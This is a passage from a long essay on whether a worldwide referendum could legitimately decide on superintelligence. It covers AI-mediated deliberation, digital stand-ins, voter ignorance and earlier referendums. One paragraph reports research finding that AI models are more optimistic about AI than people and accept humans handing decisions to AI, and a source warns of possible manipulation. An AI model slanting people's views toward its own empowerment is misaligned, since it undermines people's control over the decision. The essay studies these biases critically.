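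Delegated voting could suit a technical question, since people could choose a delegate without studying neural networks themselves. But it would concentrate power. Germany's Pirate Party used delegated voting online for several years, and Kling and colleagues found in 2015 that a few "super-voters" had collected a large share of the delegations. These super-voters mostly voted with the majority, but a celebrity holding 50 million people's delegated votes on superintelligence might not. Delegated voting also makes it harder to keep votes secret, because people can hold a delegate to account only if they can see how the delegate voted.

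AI could help people choose their delegates. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes work on using it to match voters with delegates who hold similar views. This might save time, but the matching software would affect who gained power.

### From interviews to a shared text

A ballot can only record answers to a question that somebody has already written. AI-mediated consultation, which Landemore would use for the first stage of her plan, lets people say what they want in their own words. The process usually has five steps:

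1. An AI system interviews each participant, asking follow-up questions when an answer is vague.
2. Software groups people or comments with similar views.
3. A language model drafts statements that many participants might accept.
4. Participants rate the drafts.
5. They criticise the leading draft, the model revises it, and they rate it again.

Polis, an open-source program for the second step, asks participants to agree or disagree with one another's short statements, and groups people who answer alike. It can then rank the statements by multiplying each one's support in the different groups. A statement with 90% support in one group and 10% in another scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. One with 60% support in both scores 0.36, although its average support is only ten points higher. The method therefore favours statements that appeal to all the groups.

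The best-known test of the later steps is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. British participants, usually in groups of five, wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system counted the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the winning statements. Participants then criticised the top statement and received revised versions.

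The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms as well as the majority's view. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, produced similar results. The human mediators were not professionals, so the 56% does not show that the machine was better than a skilled facilitator. The model was also old, based on one DeepMind built in 2022, and newer systems write much better.

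The method would be difficult to scale up to the whole world. If everyone started in a group of five, and the machine then merged the groups' statements five at a time, 5.6 billion people would need 14 rounds to reach a single text. If each round kept 90% of the distinct points, only 23% would survive to the end. The final text might say too little for anyone to object to.

Later trials have involved more people and real decisions. In 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, about a tenth of the city, used Polis to discuss its future, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit summarised roughly 4,000 ideas. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long written responses to a land-use dispute. Anthropic's interviews reached more people than either. These trials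 show that AI can process far more text than a city's staff could read, but they do not show that participants would recognise their own views in the result.

In an example from Weinberg, 10,000 people comment on a transit plan, and 200 of them say it would harm a particular immigrant neighbourhood. An automated summary may fold their complaint into a general category such as "community impact", or drop it. Summaries also tend to overstate agreement and, when people write in several languages, to frame the issue as it is framed in the majority language.

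### What generative social choice guarantees

Generative social choice, a method Fish, Gölz and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses part of this problem with a mathematical guarantee. It produces a short list of statements rather than one consensus text, and assigns each participant to one of them, in groups of equal size.

Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, with 20 people assigned to each. The procedure looks for the statement that some group of 20 would support most strongly, measuring a group's support by its least enthusiastic member. It assigns those 20 people to that statement, sets them aside, and repeats the search with the other 80. This guarantees that no 20 people can complain that the list ignored a view they share. More exactly, there is no possible statement that 20 people would all rate at or above some level while each rates their assigned statement below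 it.

In a pilot on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users, 93 of 100 participants felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the five statements. But the proof assumes that the language model always finds the best statement for a group and correctly predicts how people would rate it. Real models can only approximate this, so the guarantee depends on how accurate their predictions are.

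The guarantee also covers fewer groups when the list is short. With ten statements for 5.6 billion adults, it would protect a shared view only if at least 560 million people held it. The world's 476 million Indigenous people could all hold the same view and still not be guaranteed a statement that represented it. With 100 statements, 56 million people would be enough, but that is too many statements for a ballot. The method could help draft the options for a referendum, but people would still have to choose between them.

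### How well can AI predict a person's answer?

The Habermas Machine predicted how participants would rank statements. A digital stand-in, an AI model of a particular person, extends this to predicting how that person would answer questions or vote.

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to stand in for that person. The stand-ins matched people's answers to a long-running US social survey about 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time. Since 69 is about 85% of 81, Park and colleagues described the stand-ins as 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

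A larger series of tests in 2025 was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their stand-ins in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and the stand-in's was only about 0.2, so the predictions explained roughly 4% of the differences between people. Rich data about each person did little to improve the model's predictions of exact answers. Its predictions were better for people who were educated, well paid and politically moderate.

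The two results conflict less than they seem to. If 69% of people answer yes to a question, a model that predicts yes for everybody is right 69% of the time without using any information about individuals. Park's interviews may also have covered topics close to the survey questions. Superintelligence would be a new question for most voters, so the weaker results of 2025 seem the better guide.

Suppose stand-ins predicted votes on the ballot question with 70% accuracy and were equally likely to be wrong about yes and no voters. If 70% of people would really vote yes, the stand-ins would report 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and a proposal that needed two-thirds would fail. They would also vote the wrong way for 1.7 billion people. A poll of 2,000 randomly chosen people would estimate the yes share to within about two percentage points. Stand-ins may be more useful for improving a poll's estimate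 than for replacing the poll. In a 2024 study of Brazilians' policy preferences, Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo found that adding a language model's predictions to a sample improved the estimate of the whole group's preferences.

### Is a correctly predicted yes consent?

Even if the predictions became perfect, people would still have to be asked. A surgeon might know for certain that a patient in the waiting room would agree to an operation, but he would still wrong her if he sedated her without asking. She consents only when she gives permission, and she has not yet given it. Asking also lets her set a condition or change her mind, and it leaves the decision with her.

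When a patient is unconscious, doctors sometimes rely on relatives to predict what she would have wanted. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that relatives and other surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time, about as often as Park's stand-ins. If that is accurate enough for a life-or-death decision in a hospital, why wouldn't it be accurate enough for a referendum?

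Doctors accept a prediction of what a patient would want because the patient cannot answer and the decision cannot wait, but nearly all of the world's adults can answer for themselves. The 2 billion people who are offline are expensive to reach, but that is a weak reason not to ask them. They have also left the least data for a model to learn from, so predictions would tend to be least accurate for the people whom the organisers most wanted to use them for.

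A person could authorise a stand-in to vote for her, as she might delegate her vote to a friend. Her consent to the delegation would be real if she understood how often the stand-in was wrong and could overrule it. The stand-in might show her its vote before casting it and give her a month to change it. Her silence would count as agreement only if it met Simmons's conditions for tacit consent. If she hasn't authorised the stand-in, its prediction that she would vote yes is only evidence of how she would vote if asked.

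An accurate stand-in would also end ballot secrecy, because a government that could run one for every citizen would know before the vote who was going to vote against it.

### Whose values does the AI bring?

AI systems that interview people, summarise their views or predict their votes have biases of their own. In July 2026 *The Economist* gave 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their beliefs since 1981. Researchers use the answers to place countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with economic security to concern with personal freedom. Most models gave answers that were more secular and favoured personal freedom more than those of even the Western democracies, according to long extracts in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026). Many African, Latin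 American and Islamic countries were at the other end of both scales. Answers from the Grok models, made by Elon Musk's xAI, also favoured personal freedom but were more sympathetic to religion.

Using Chinese models as well as American ones would probably not balance this, because *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered values surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. Answers also depend on the language of the question. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, put 260 survey questions to four models in English and in two forms of written Chinese, and the answers varied more with the language than with the model. Hannah Waight and colleagues, whose work *The Economist* described, found that models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom.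 A worldwide consultation that used one model to interview everyone could therefore be slanted differently in each language.

Models also have leanings about AI itself. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and similar models are much more optimistic than people about human-level AI. In a small exploratory test, *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) found that models generally accepted humans handing decisions over to AI if the gains in welfare were large enough. None of this proves that anyone intended these leanings. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* (Springer Nature Communities), by a researcher who found such a gap in sentiment, makes the same point but adds that the gap leaves room for manipulation, deliberate or not.

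A model can accurately summarise opinions it doesn't share, just as a secular journalist can report a sermon. The risk of distortion is greatest when an AI company summarises the public's views about AI, because the company has an interest in the result. A summary can mislead even if every statement in it is true. For example, it could defensibly describe the 34% of Americans who chose "only after confirmation" in Bryson Gillette's poll either as supporting superintelligence with safeguards or as opposing it for now. The company would have a commercial reason to prefer the first description.

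Landemore suggests having several companies' models write the summary. This would expose some errors, but not a bias shared by all the models or an interest shared by all the companies. Weinberg proposes that independent testers check whether a tool preserves dissenting and uncommon views as well as human summarisers do, and that public bodies refuse to use any tool that fails. The testers could, for example, plant 200 comments raising a known objection among 10,000 others and see whether the objection reaches the final report. Participants should also be able to see and correct how the system classified their answers.

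## Can voters who do not understand the question still decide well?

Even a perfect count can only measure what people think, and most voters in a worldwide referendum would know little about superintelligence. The result could still be good. A large group can be right even when most of its members are unsure, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

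In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. His theorem makes three assumptions:

- Voters choose between two options, one of which is correct.
- Each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and all are equally likely to be right.
- The votes are independent, so knowing that one voter is right gives no clue about the others.

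Under these assumptions, larger groups are right more often, and a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Take three voters who are each right 55% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.55³, or 16.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 40.8%. The majority is therefore right about 57.5% of the time, slightly more often than one voter alone. The improvement grows with the number of voters:

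| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | 51% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 51.5% | 42.5% |
| 101 | 84% | 58% | 16% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 74% | Under 0.1% |

When each voter is right only 45% of the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and a group of 1,001 is almost sure to choose the wrong option. In a worldwide referendum with 3.7 billion voters, the majority would be practically certain to be right if each voter was right 50.01% of the time, and practically certain to be wrong if that figure was 49.99%.

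Some voters can understand the question less well than others, as long as voters are right more than half the time on average. Suppose 90% of them toss a coin and 10% know the answer. The coin-tossers split almost evenly, so about 55% of all votes are right and the informed minority decides the result. But if the uninformed voters lean slightly the wrong way and are right only 44% of the time, the share of correct votes is 0.9 × 44% + 10%, or 49.6%, and a large electorate chooses wrongly. An electorate can therefore decide well despite widespread ignorance if the ignorant voters have no common leaning. Real votes are also correlated, so billions of them amount to far fewer independent judgements.

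### Which side of one half would voters be on?

Voters have no track record of judging whether people can control a superintelligence. Nobody has built one, so no one can check their judgments against what happens, as people can with a weather forecaster's predictions each day.

Voters' record on other subjects is a poor guide to how well they would decide this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people can be right about most questions of a broad type and still be usually wrong about a narrower type, such as trials in which an honest-seeming witness is lying. Questions about superintelligence may be another such type. Nearly all voters draw the same reassurance from having survived every technology so far, but it may be worth very little, because they would have survived those technologies whether or not the next one was deadly. Films about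 robot uprisings could mislead voters in the other direction.

Adding voters cannot make up for evidence that misleads most of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem than Condorcet's, in which large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong. If the evidence available to the public has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer, even an enormous electorate will be right only about 70% of the time.

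In Bryson Gillette's poll, Americans who knew more about AI were more opposed to superhuman AI. That suggests uninformed voters might lean towards approving it, but it doesn't show that approval is the wrong answer. People who follow AI closely may have heard more warnings, or may want different things.

Parts of the question may have no correct answer. How much risk is worth taking for better medicine depends on what people value, and two people who agree on every fact can disagree about it. The theorem could still apply without a universal moral truth if a society's existing standards determined the correct answer independently of the vote. But the world's societies may not share a standard for this risk. In that case, a vote can be a fair way to settle the disagreement, but there would be no correct answer for voters to find.

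Voters may also be answering different questions. A 75-year-old with cancer might think that superintelligence is a good gamble for her and a terrible one for her grandchildren. If she votes for what is best for her while her neighbour votes for what is best for humanity, Condorcet's arithmetic does not apply to their votes, because it assumes that voters are judging the same question.

### Rational ignorance

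The economist Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) why many voters never learn enough to decide better. Studying an issue takes time, and one vote hardly ever changes the result, so a voter who cares only about her own interests gains almost nothing by studying. Later writers called this rational ignorance.

Suppose 3.7 billion people vote and the yes share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60%. That range contains 740 million possible totals, so the chance that a single vote decides the result is about 1 in 740 million. If the right decision is worth $1 million to a voter, changing her vote from wrong to right is worth about a seventh of a cent to her, while a ten-hour briefing would take $50 worth of her time.

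The calculation changes if she cares about other people. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan pointed out in 2007 that in a larger electorate each vote is less likely to matter, but more people benefit if it does. If the right decision is worth $100 to each of eight billion people, it is worth $800 billion, and a 1 in 740 million chance of bringing it about is worth about $1,080. A voter who gave everyone's interests equal weight would have good reason to spend $50 of her time studying. How much people would study therefore depends partly on whether they see voting as a duty to others.

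Few people describe their behaviour in Downs's terms. In gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse September 2025* (2025), the official survey after a Swiss vote on digital identity and property tax, 34% of non-voters said they had forgotten to vote, 11% that the subjects were too complicated, and only 6% that their single vote did not matter. But these are reasons for not voting, and people could still learn little about a question because their vote has so little influence, even if they have never thought about it that way. The NameDrop experiments also suggest that this is only part of the explanation, because participants barely looked at the terms even when deciding for themselves whether to join.

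### Jason Brennan's case against uninformed voters

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, thinks voters' ignorance undermines their right to rule. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he imagines a jury that convicts a defendant without paying attention to the evidence. The defendant could rightly object to the sentence, and Brennan argues that citizens can likewise object when an ignorant or biased electorate makes an important decision for them. He thinks people have a right to expect anyone who holds power over them to use it competently and in good faith. He suggests experimenting with epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, for example by giving extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge.

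This argument is strongest for a decision like the one on the invented ballot, where an ignorant majority could put billions of people at risk of death.

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some citizens judge better than others, but argues that nobody can identify the better judges beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. It would be hard to write a test that identified them for this ballot. Many of the people best qualified to write one work for AI companies, and questions about neural networks would not reveal which voters could tell an independent inspectorate from one that serves the companies it inspects.

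Education would be a poor substitute for a test of understanding. In the Swiss vote on digital identity, gfs.bern found that 67% of university graduates voted yes, against 38% of people whose highest qualification was an apprenticeship. Giving graduates more votes would have turned a very close result into a comfortable win. But 81% of voters found the proposal fairly easy to understand. Graduates may have expected to use a digital identity more, or trusted the authorities more, and neither would justify giving them extra votes.

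Brennan can answer that democracies already exclude children without testing each child, but an age limit treats people equally over their lives because everyone is a child for a time. A knowledge test could shut out the same poor communities for generations. Brennan has also proposed letting everybody vote and take a short quiz, then using statistics to estimate how the same population would have voted if it had been well informed. Nobody would lose the vote, but the result would have the same weakness as a digital stand-in's answer, which is that the people themselves never gave it.

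Hélène Landemore defends ordinary voters on different grounds. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argued that a large and varied group can outperform a small group of experts, because the experts tend to think alike and miss the same things. A nurse, a soldier and a farmer might each notice a way an inspection system could fail that computer scientists had missed. This argument supports an assembly better than a referendum, because a ballot gives the nurse no way to explain what she has noticed.

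Brennan's principle also causes problems for rule by experts. Specialists disagree about whether anyone can control superintelligence, so they probably would not be competent to approve it either. If no group is competent, the principle gives everyone a reason to object to whoever takes the risk.

### Voting by shortcut

Downs thought that sensible voters would rely on other people for information. The political scientist Arthur Lupia tested how well this works by studying an unusually confusing ballot from 1988, when Californians voted on five competing proposals to reform car insurance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader’s Prop. 103*, the campaigns spent more than $81 million, over three-quarters of it on the insurance industry's side. The parties gave voters little guidance, and some of the industry's money went to groups that looked like consumer organisations.

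In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) used a survey of 339 voters in Los Angeles County. The voters answered questions about which proposals would introduce policies such as discounts for good drivers or limits on lawyers' fees, and about what position the insurance industry had taken. Lupia compared well-informed voters who knew the industry's position with two groups of poorly informed voters, one that knew it and one that did not. The table shows by how many percentage points each poorly informed group's vote differed from the well-informed group's.

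| Proposal | Knew the industry's position | Did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| 100, which trial lawyers backed | 0.5 | 27.8 |
| 101, which limited some injury claims | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 103, which the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader backed | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| 104, the industry's own plan | 0 | 17.8 |
| 106, which limited lawyers' fees | 2.0 | 34.8 |

Voters who knew almost nothing about a proposal except the insurance industry's position on it voted very much like those who knew its contents. Proposition 103, the Nader proposal, passed despite the industry's spending. The Los Angeles Times' *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests* said that, of the proposals, voters associated it least with narrow special interests.

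The match was probably less close than the table suggests. Lupia's knowledge score gave credit for leaving wrong answers blank, so nearly half of a group of random guessers would have counted as well informed. The shortcut still makes a large difference when the same answers are scored more strictly, with gaps of 3 to 8 points for people who knew the industry's position and 11 to 36 points for those who did not.

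But voting like informed people helps only if informed people vote for what they want. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins tested this in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, using interviews with 1,002 voters leaving polling stations in San Diego in 2008. They asked about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to get half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Before mentioning the proposal, they asked voters whether they wanted substantially more renewable energy even if it raised their bills.

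More than a quarter then reported a vote that contradicted their answer. Among people who wanted more renewable energy, 35.7% had voted no, while only 12.5% of those who did not want it had voted yes. Voters who knew the facts, or knew that the energy companies opposed the proposal, were no more consistent than voters who knew neither. Burnett and colleagues think the pattern supports an earlier theory of the "defensive no", in which people reject a complicated proposal because they are unsure what it would do.

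Some of these voters may have understood the proposal very well. Environmental groups, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, opposed it as badly written, so someone who favoured renewable energy could have had good reasons to vote no. The cues also conflicted, because energy companies opposed the proposal too, which suggested that environmentalists should vote yes.

### What shortcuts would the ballot question offer?

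Voters in a referendum on superintelligence would hear many endorsements, including those of AI companies, scientists, religious leaders and their own governments. Lupia and McCubbins found that an endorsement is useful when the endorser is knowledgeable and trustworthy. Penalties for lying, ways to check claims and published campaign spending can give voters reasons to trust an endorser.

The AI companies would be the nearest equivalent of the insurers, but their position would be harder to interpret. Californians could guess that a proposal the insurers opposed might lower their premiums. OpenAI might support a yes vote because it wanted strict inspections, because it wanted permission to build, or because it expected inspections to burden its smaller competitors more than itself. A voter who distrusted the company would not know which way to vote.

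Scientists know more about AI, but they disagree, and most of the world's voters have never heard of Yoshua Bengio or Geoffrey Hinton. A voter may learn more when people who normally oppose each other give the same advice. Steve Bannon and Mary Robinson both signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and their politics differ so much that they are unlikely to share a hidden interest. National governments would be the most familiar endorsers, but a government that hoped to win the AI race would have a conflict of interest, because it would be advising its citizens on its own plans.

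Some of the help could be printed on the ballot. Burnett and colleagues recommend short official summaries modelled on food nutrition labels. They cite Oregon's ballots, which allow 25 words on what a yes vote would do and 25 on what a no vote would do. Such a summary would improve the invented question by settling what a no vote means. However, someone would have to write the summary, and in California rival campaigns often go to court over the wording.

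### Oregon's citizens' statements

Oregon has tried having a small group of voters advise the rest. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen people, chosen to resemble the state's electorate, spend five days studying one ballot proposal. They question outside experts and the campaigns on each side, then write a one-page statement of the most important findings and arguments. The state prints the statement in the pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

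*Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* describes an online experiment in which only some voters read one of the review's first statements. Reading it changed what people knew, how they weighed competing values and how they intended to vote. A separate telephone survey produced more mixed findings. Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023) later confirmed the effect on knowledge with a larger sample in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*. They found little sign that readers accepted only the facts that suited their side, although people who already trusted this kind of deliberation learned more.

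This is good evidence that a short statement can teach people something, but the statements did not decide the first elections in which Oregon used them. In 2010 the panel on longer prison sentences for some repeat offenders opposed the proposal by 21 to 3, and voters passed it with 57%. The panel on medical marijuana shops narrowly favoured that proposal, and voters rejected it. Many voters never read the statements, and those who did could still disagree with the panel.

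A citizen panel's statement can also work as a shortcut. In *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, Gastil (2014) argues that voters who lack time would do better to follow people like themselves who have studied the issue than to follow a party. For the worldwide ballot, a panel of 24 in each of the UN's 193 member states would take fewer than 200,000 hours of members' time in total, while briefing everyone would take 80 billion. If panels in China, the United States and Nigeria all concluded that "controllable" was too vague to vote on, that would be important for voters elsewhere to know. The panels would do less well on whether superintelligence is safe, because nobody has built one and there are no figures to check claims against, as Oregon's panels could do with the state's figures on prison costs.

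### Austria and Sweden vote on nuclear power

Of earlier referendum subjects, nuclear power is probably the closest to superintelligence, because voters had to compare a familiar benefit with an unlikely disaster that experts disagreed about. On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to switch on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, near Vienna. They rejected it by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. The vote was binding, and the station has never produced nuclear power. Parliament banned nuclear power stations the following month.

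It is hard to tell how much the result reflected voters' judgement of nuclear safety. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. He stayed after losing and won the next election. Lower Austria, the province where the station stands, narrowly voted yes. Vorarlberg, at the other end of the country, voted no by about 84%, after years of protest against a Swiss plan for a reactor just across the border. So opposition did not simply increase with closeness to the risk. A narrow majority of the country voted no, even though the cost of refusing was easy to see because the station had already been paid for.

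Sweden held an advisory vote on 23 March 1980, a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in the United States. It offered three options:

| Option | Main content | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finish and use 12 reactors, then phase out nuclear power | 18.9% |
| 2 | The same, with more energy saving and public ownership | 39.1% |
| 3 | Build no more reactors and close the six already running within ten years | 38.7% |

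Another 3.3% returned blank ballots. All three options ended in a phase-out, so supporters of permanent nuclear power had no option to vote for. The first two options, which had the same main text and allowed the use of all 12 reactors, won 58% of the vote between them. A newspaper could truthfully report that Swedes had voted for more reactors, or that nearly everyone had voted to phase out nuclear power. Political parties backed each option, which gave voters a simple shortcut but also made the vote partly a contest between parties.

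Sweden's parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor but later abandoned that plan, and six reactors are still running. If a referendum on superintelligence offered three options (never, only after inspection, and no special restriction), the middle one might similarly win without a majority, and politicians could then argue for decades about what the voters had meant.

### Switzerland's vote on digital identity

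On 28 September 2025, Swiss voters approved a digital identity, or e-ID, by 50.4% to 49.6%. They had rejected an earlier version in 2021, mainly because private companies would have issued it, according to the Swiss federal government's *e-ID Act*. The government then put the state in charge of issuing the e-ID, made it free and voluntary, and let people keep their own data. The 2021 rejection therefore led to a better proposal. Rejecting superintelligence in a referendum could do the same, provided nobody built it in the meantime.

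Besides the 81% of voters who found this proposal fairly easy to understand, 64% told gfs.bern that they had known from the start how they would vote. But about a quarter on each side gave no reason when asked. Few people can judge whether the cryptography in an identity app is sound, and many voters seem to have judged the people in charge of it instead. Among those with very high trust in the federal data protection commissioner, 79% voted yes, compared with 16% of those with little trust. Voters on the invented ballot would probably rely on their trust in the inspectors in much the same way. That is reasonable if the inspectors have a record, as the Swiss commissioner did, but the inspectorate on the ballot does not exist yet.

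The close result surprised many people, because a poll in mid-September had put support at 59%. Swissinfo's *Five lessons from Swiss voters’ acceptance of e-ID* attributes much of the gap to a property tax question on the same ballot. The promise of lower taxes brought out voters in conservative rural areas, and many of them also voted against the e-ID. If countries held a worldwide vote on the same day as their own elections, local tax disputes could affect the result on superintelligence too.

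Only about a third of the cantons voted yes, so the e-ID would have failed under a rule requiring a majority of both voters and cantons. In June 2026 the government postponed the e-ID's launch beyond the end of the year to improve security, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss e-ID delayed to beef up security* (2026). Some no voters may therefore have had sensible worries, even if few could have named the technical problem.

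### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. They chose limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large developments.

*Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists the measures by type, so the word voters chose on the ballot can be separated from its effect. Twenty-eight measures proposed a limit or expressed opposition, and voters approved 27 of them, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Voters rejected all 13 measures that would have helped data centres, for example by rezoning residential land, or expressed support for them.

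A habit of voting no when in doubt would explain the 13 rejections but not the 27 approvals. Voters seem to have known which answer would restrict data centres and given it, whether it was yes or no. A preference for the status quo fits the results better if it means keeping the town the same rather than the law. A yes vote for a ban changes the law to keep the fields and the power supply as they are. In the same way, people who like the world as it is might vote to ban superintelligence, even though a worldwide ban would be a new law.

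The country as a whole agreed less than the 40 victories suggest. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so the votes mostly took place where opponents had already organised. Nine of the 41 were non-binding. But opposition was also strong elsewhere. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes as Democrats swept* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

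Local costs are easier to judge than global risks, partly because people have seen them before. Campaigners told Mahoney that voters kept bringing up their utility bills, and a resident worried about noise can drive to another town and listen. If a town decides wrongly, it will find out within a few years and can usually change its rules. Voters have no earlier case of superintelligence to examine, and the first clear evidence that they had been wrong might come too late to help.

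Voters in a small town also have more reason to study the question. If 3,000 people vote and the yes share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60%, one vote has about a 1 in 600 chance of deciding the result, compared with 1 in 740 million in a worldwide vote. Neighbours will use the same water and pay similar bills, so voters can rely on the advice of a friend who has read the planning documents.

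These voters are good judges of local costs, but not necessarily of the whole issue. Most of the benefits of a data centre go to people who live elsewhere and had no vote. Someone who opposes one because of her electricity bill may have no view on superintelligence, and someone terrified of superintelligence may have voted the same way. None of the 41 measures covered superintelligence, and Bloomington's ban on it came from the council. The results therefore don't show how a town would vote on superintelligence, even though data centres might be used to build it.

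## What happens to a vote when the voters influence one another?

If a thousand residents of a town all take their view of a data centre from the one neighbour who has read the planning documents, their thousand votes reflect only her judgement. That may improve the result, since she probably knows more than they do. But if she has misread a table, the other votes won't correct her mistake. The Condorcet jury theorem's guarantee that large electorates are reliable holds only if voters make their mistakes independently.

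### The effective number of voters

Statisticians use a correlation, *r*, to describe how far two voters tend to be right or wrong together. It is 0 if one voter's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both are always right or wrong together. When *n* voters have an average correlation of *r*, their combined vote contains about as much information as the votes of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

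independent voters. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how widely the result would scatter if people could rerun the vote. For independent votes, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, and dividing *n* by the same factor gives the number of independent voters whose average would scatter equally.

Suppose all eight billion people vote and *r* is 0.01. The bottom of the fraction is then about 80 million, so the effective number of voters is about 100.

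| Average correlation | Effective number if 1,000 people vote | If 8 billion people vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 8 billion |
| 0.001 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |

A correlation of 0.01 between two friends' votes would be too small to notice. If each friend is right 55% of the time, the correlation raises the chance that both are right from 30.25% to 30.5%. But if every pair of voters is correlated that much, going from a thousand voters to eight billion adds the equivalent of only nine independent voters.

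The formula measures statistical information and doesn't reduce anyone's right to vote. Two sisters who always agree may have only one opinion between them, but each could lose her own life if superintelligence goes wrong. The formula also doesn't apply to what people want. If 100 million farmers oppose superintelligence for the same reason, they add little evidence about whether it is dangerous, but 100 million people still don't want it.

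The correlation between voters, *r*, is only a rough guide to how often the majority is right, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. Suppose each voter is right 55% of the time and *r* is 0.01. If the correlation comes from many small influences, the majority of eight billion voters is right about 84% of the time, as 100 independent voters would be. But *r* is also 0.01 if one voter in ten copies a single source that is also right 55% of the time, since the chance that two random voters both copied it is 0.1 × 0.1. Correct votes from the other 90% make up about 49.5% of the total, just short of a majority, so the electorate is right only when the source is, which is 55% of the time.

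Influence can also make each voter more accurate. If talking to others raised everyone's accuracy from 55% to 60% and left *r* at 0.01, the majority would be right about 98% of the time instead of 84%. If the conversations also raised *r* to 0.04, nearly all of that gain would disappear. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is larger.

### Agreement without accuracy

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, factual questions such as how many assaults took place in Switzerland in 2006. Students answered each question five times and earned money for answers near the truth. Between rounds they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's answers.

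Students who saw other people's answers moved closer together, but the group's combined answer did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer tended to end up near the edge of the group's range, so their agreement could mislead anyone who consulted it. The students also became more confident. In a referendum, a voter who watches her friends converge on yes may feel surer of it, even though her friends have learned only each other's opinions.

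However, a group can lose diversity without becoming less accurate. Suppose the true answer is 100, and two people say 80 and 140. Their average is 110. If both see the average and adopt it, the group's average is still off by 10, but each person is closer to the truth. Becker (2018) notes in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that a later analysis of the Zurich data found this pattern, with individual errors shrinking as the answers converged.

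Experiments on estimates are only indirect evidence about yes-or-no votes, because a referendum counts votes rather than averaging estimates. Suppose five people would permit superintelligence if the risk of disaster were below 1%. They put the risk at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 3% and 20%, so yes would win three to two. The average of their estimates is about 4.8%. If they all moved to that average, all five would vote no, even though nobody had learned a new fact about AI.

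### Who listens to whom

In 2017, Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola first published an experiment, also included in Becker's dissertation, that had a more hopeful result than the Zurich one. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Some worked alone, while others were in networks of 40, where they saw the average answer of the people they were linked to and could revise their own answer twice. In the decentralised networks everyone had the same number of links, while in the centralised ones one person had far more than the rest.

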